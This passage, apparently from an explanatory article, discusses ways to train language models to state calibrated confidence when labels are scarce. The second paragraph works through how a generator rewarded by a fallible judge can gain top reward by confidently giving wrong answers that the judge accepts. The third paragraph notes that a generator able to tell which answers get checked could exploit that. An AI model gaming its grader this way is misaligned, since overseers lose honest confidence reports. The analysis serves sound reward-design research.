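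Jenane and colleagues had more success with a training target that uses fewer labels. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. They then used labels on a separate set of answers to fit a two-parameter curve that converts this variation into a probability of error. After training to predict that probability, the generator had a calibration error of 0.07 on trivia and 0.03 on GSM8K. A few hundred labels would probably be enough to fit the curve. But this method can't detect an error that the generator makes every time, because the sampled answers all agree.

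Another reply is to produce the labels automatically. Liu and Wang checked claims against evidence from web searches, which works for published facts. Using a reference-free judge for the labels would bring back the original problem. If a is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, RLCR's expected reward becomes a² − (q − a)². A wrong answer that the judge always accepts then earns the maximum reward of 1 when the stated confidence q is 100%. The generator's confidence would be calibrated to the judge's verdict rather than to the truth. A judge that commits to its own answer before grading the generator's would be harder to fool, but only on questions it can solve.

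The objection is much weaker if people can label some answers to the real questions, even if labelling is expensive. Suppose a developer labels a random 5% of them and gives no reward on the rest. The expected reward is one-twentieth of what it would be with full labelling, so the generator still earns the most by answering accurately and reporting its confidence honestly. Each answer provides less information for training, and the generator must not be able to tell which answers people will check.

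For questions that nobody can label even afterwards, a developer has to rely on calibration transferring from questions that do have labels, and that transfer is hard to test. The studies above measured it on tasks with known answers, most of them short, such as trivia, exam questions and school maths. Those results are weak evidence of how well calibration would transfer to a long research report. A developer could run a more realistic test by leaving one difficult kind of task out of training and paying experts to label a small sample of it afterwards. The developer could then use the same labels to recalibrate the stated probabilities.
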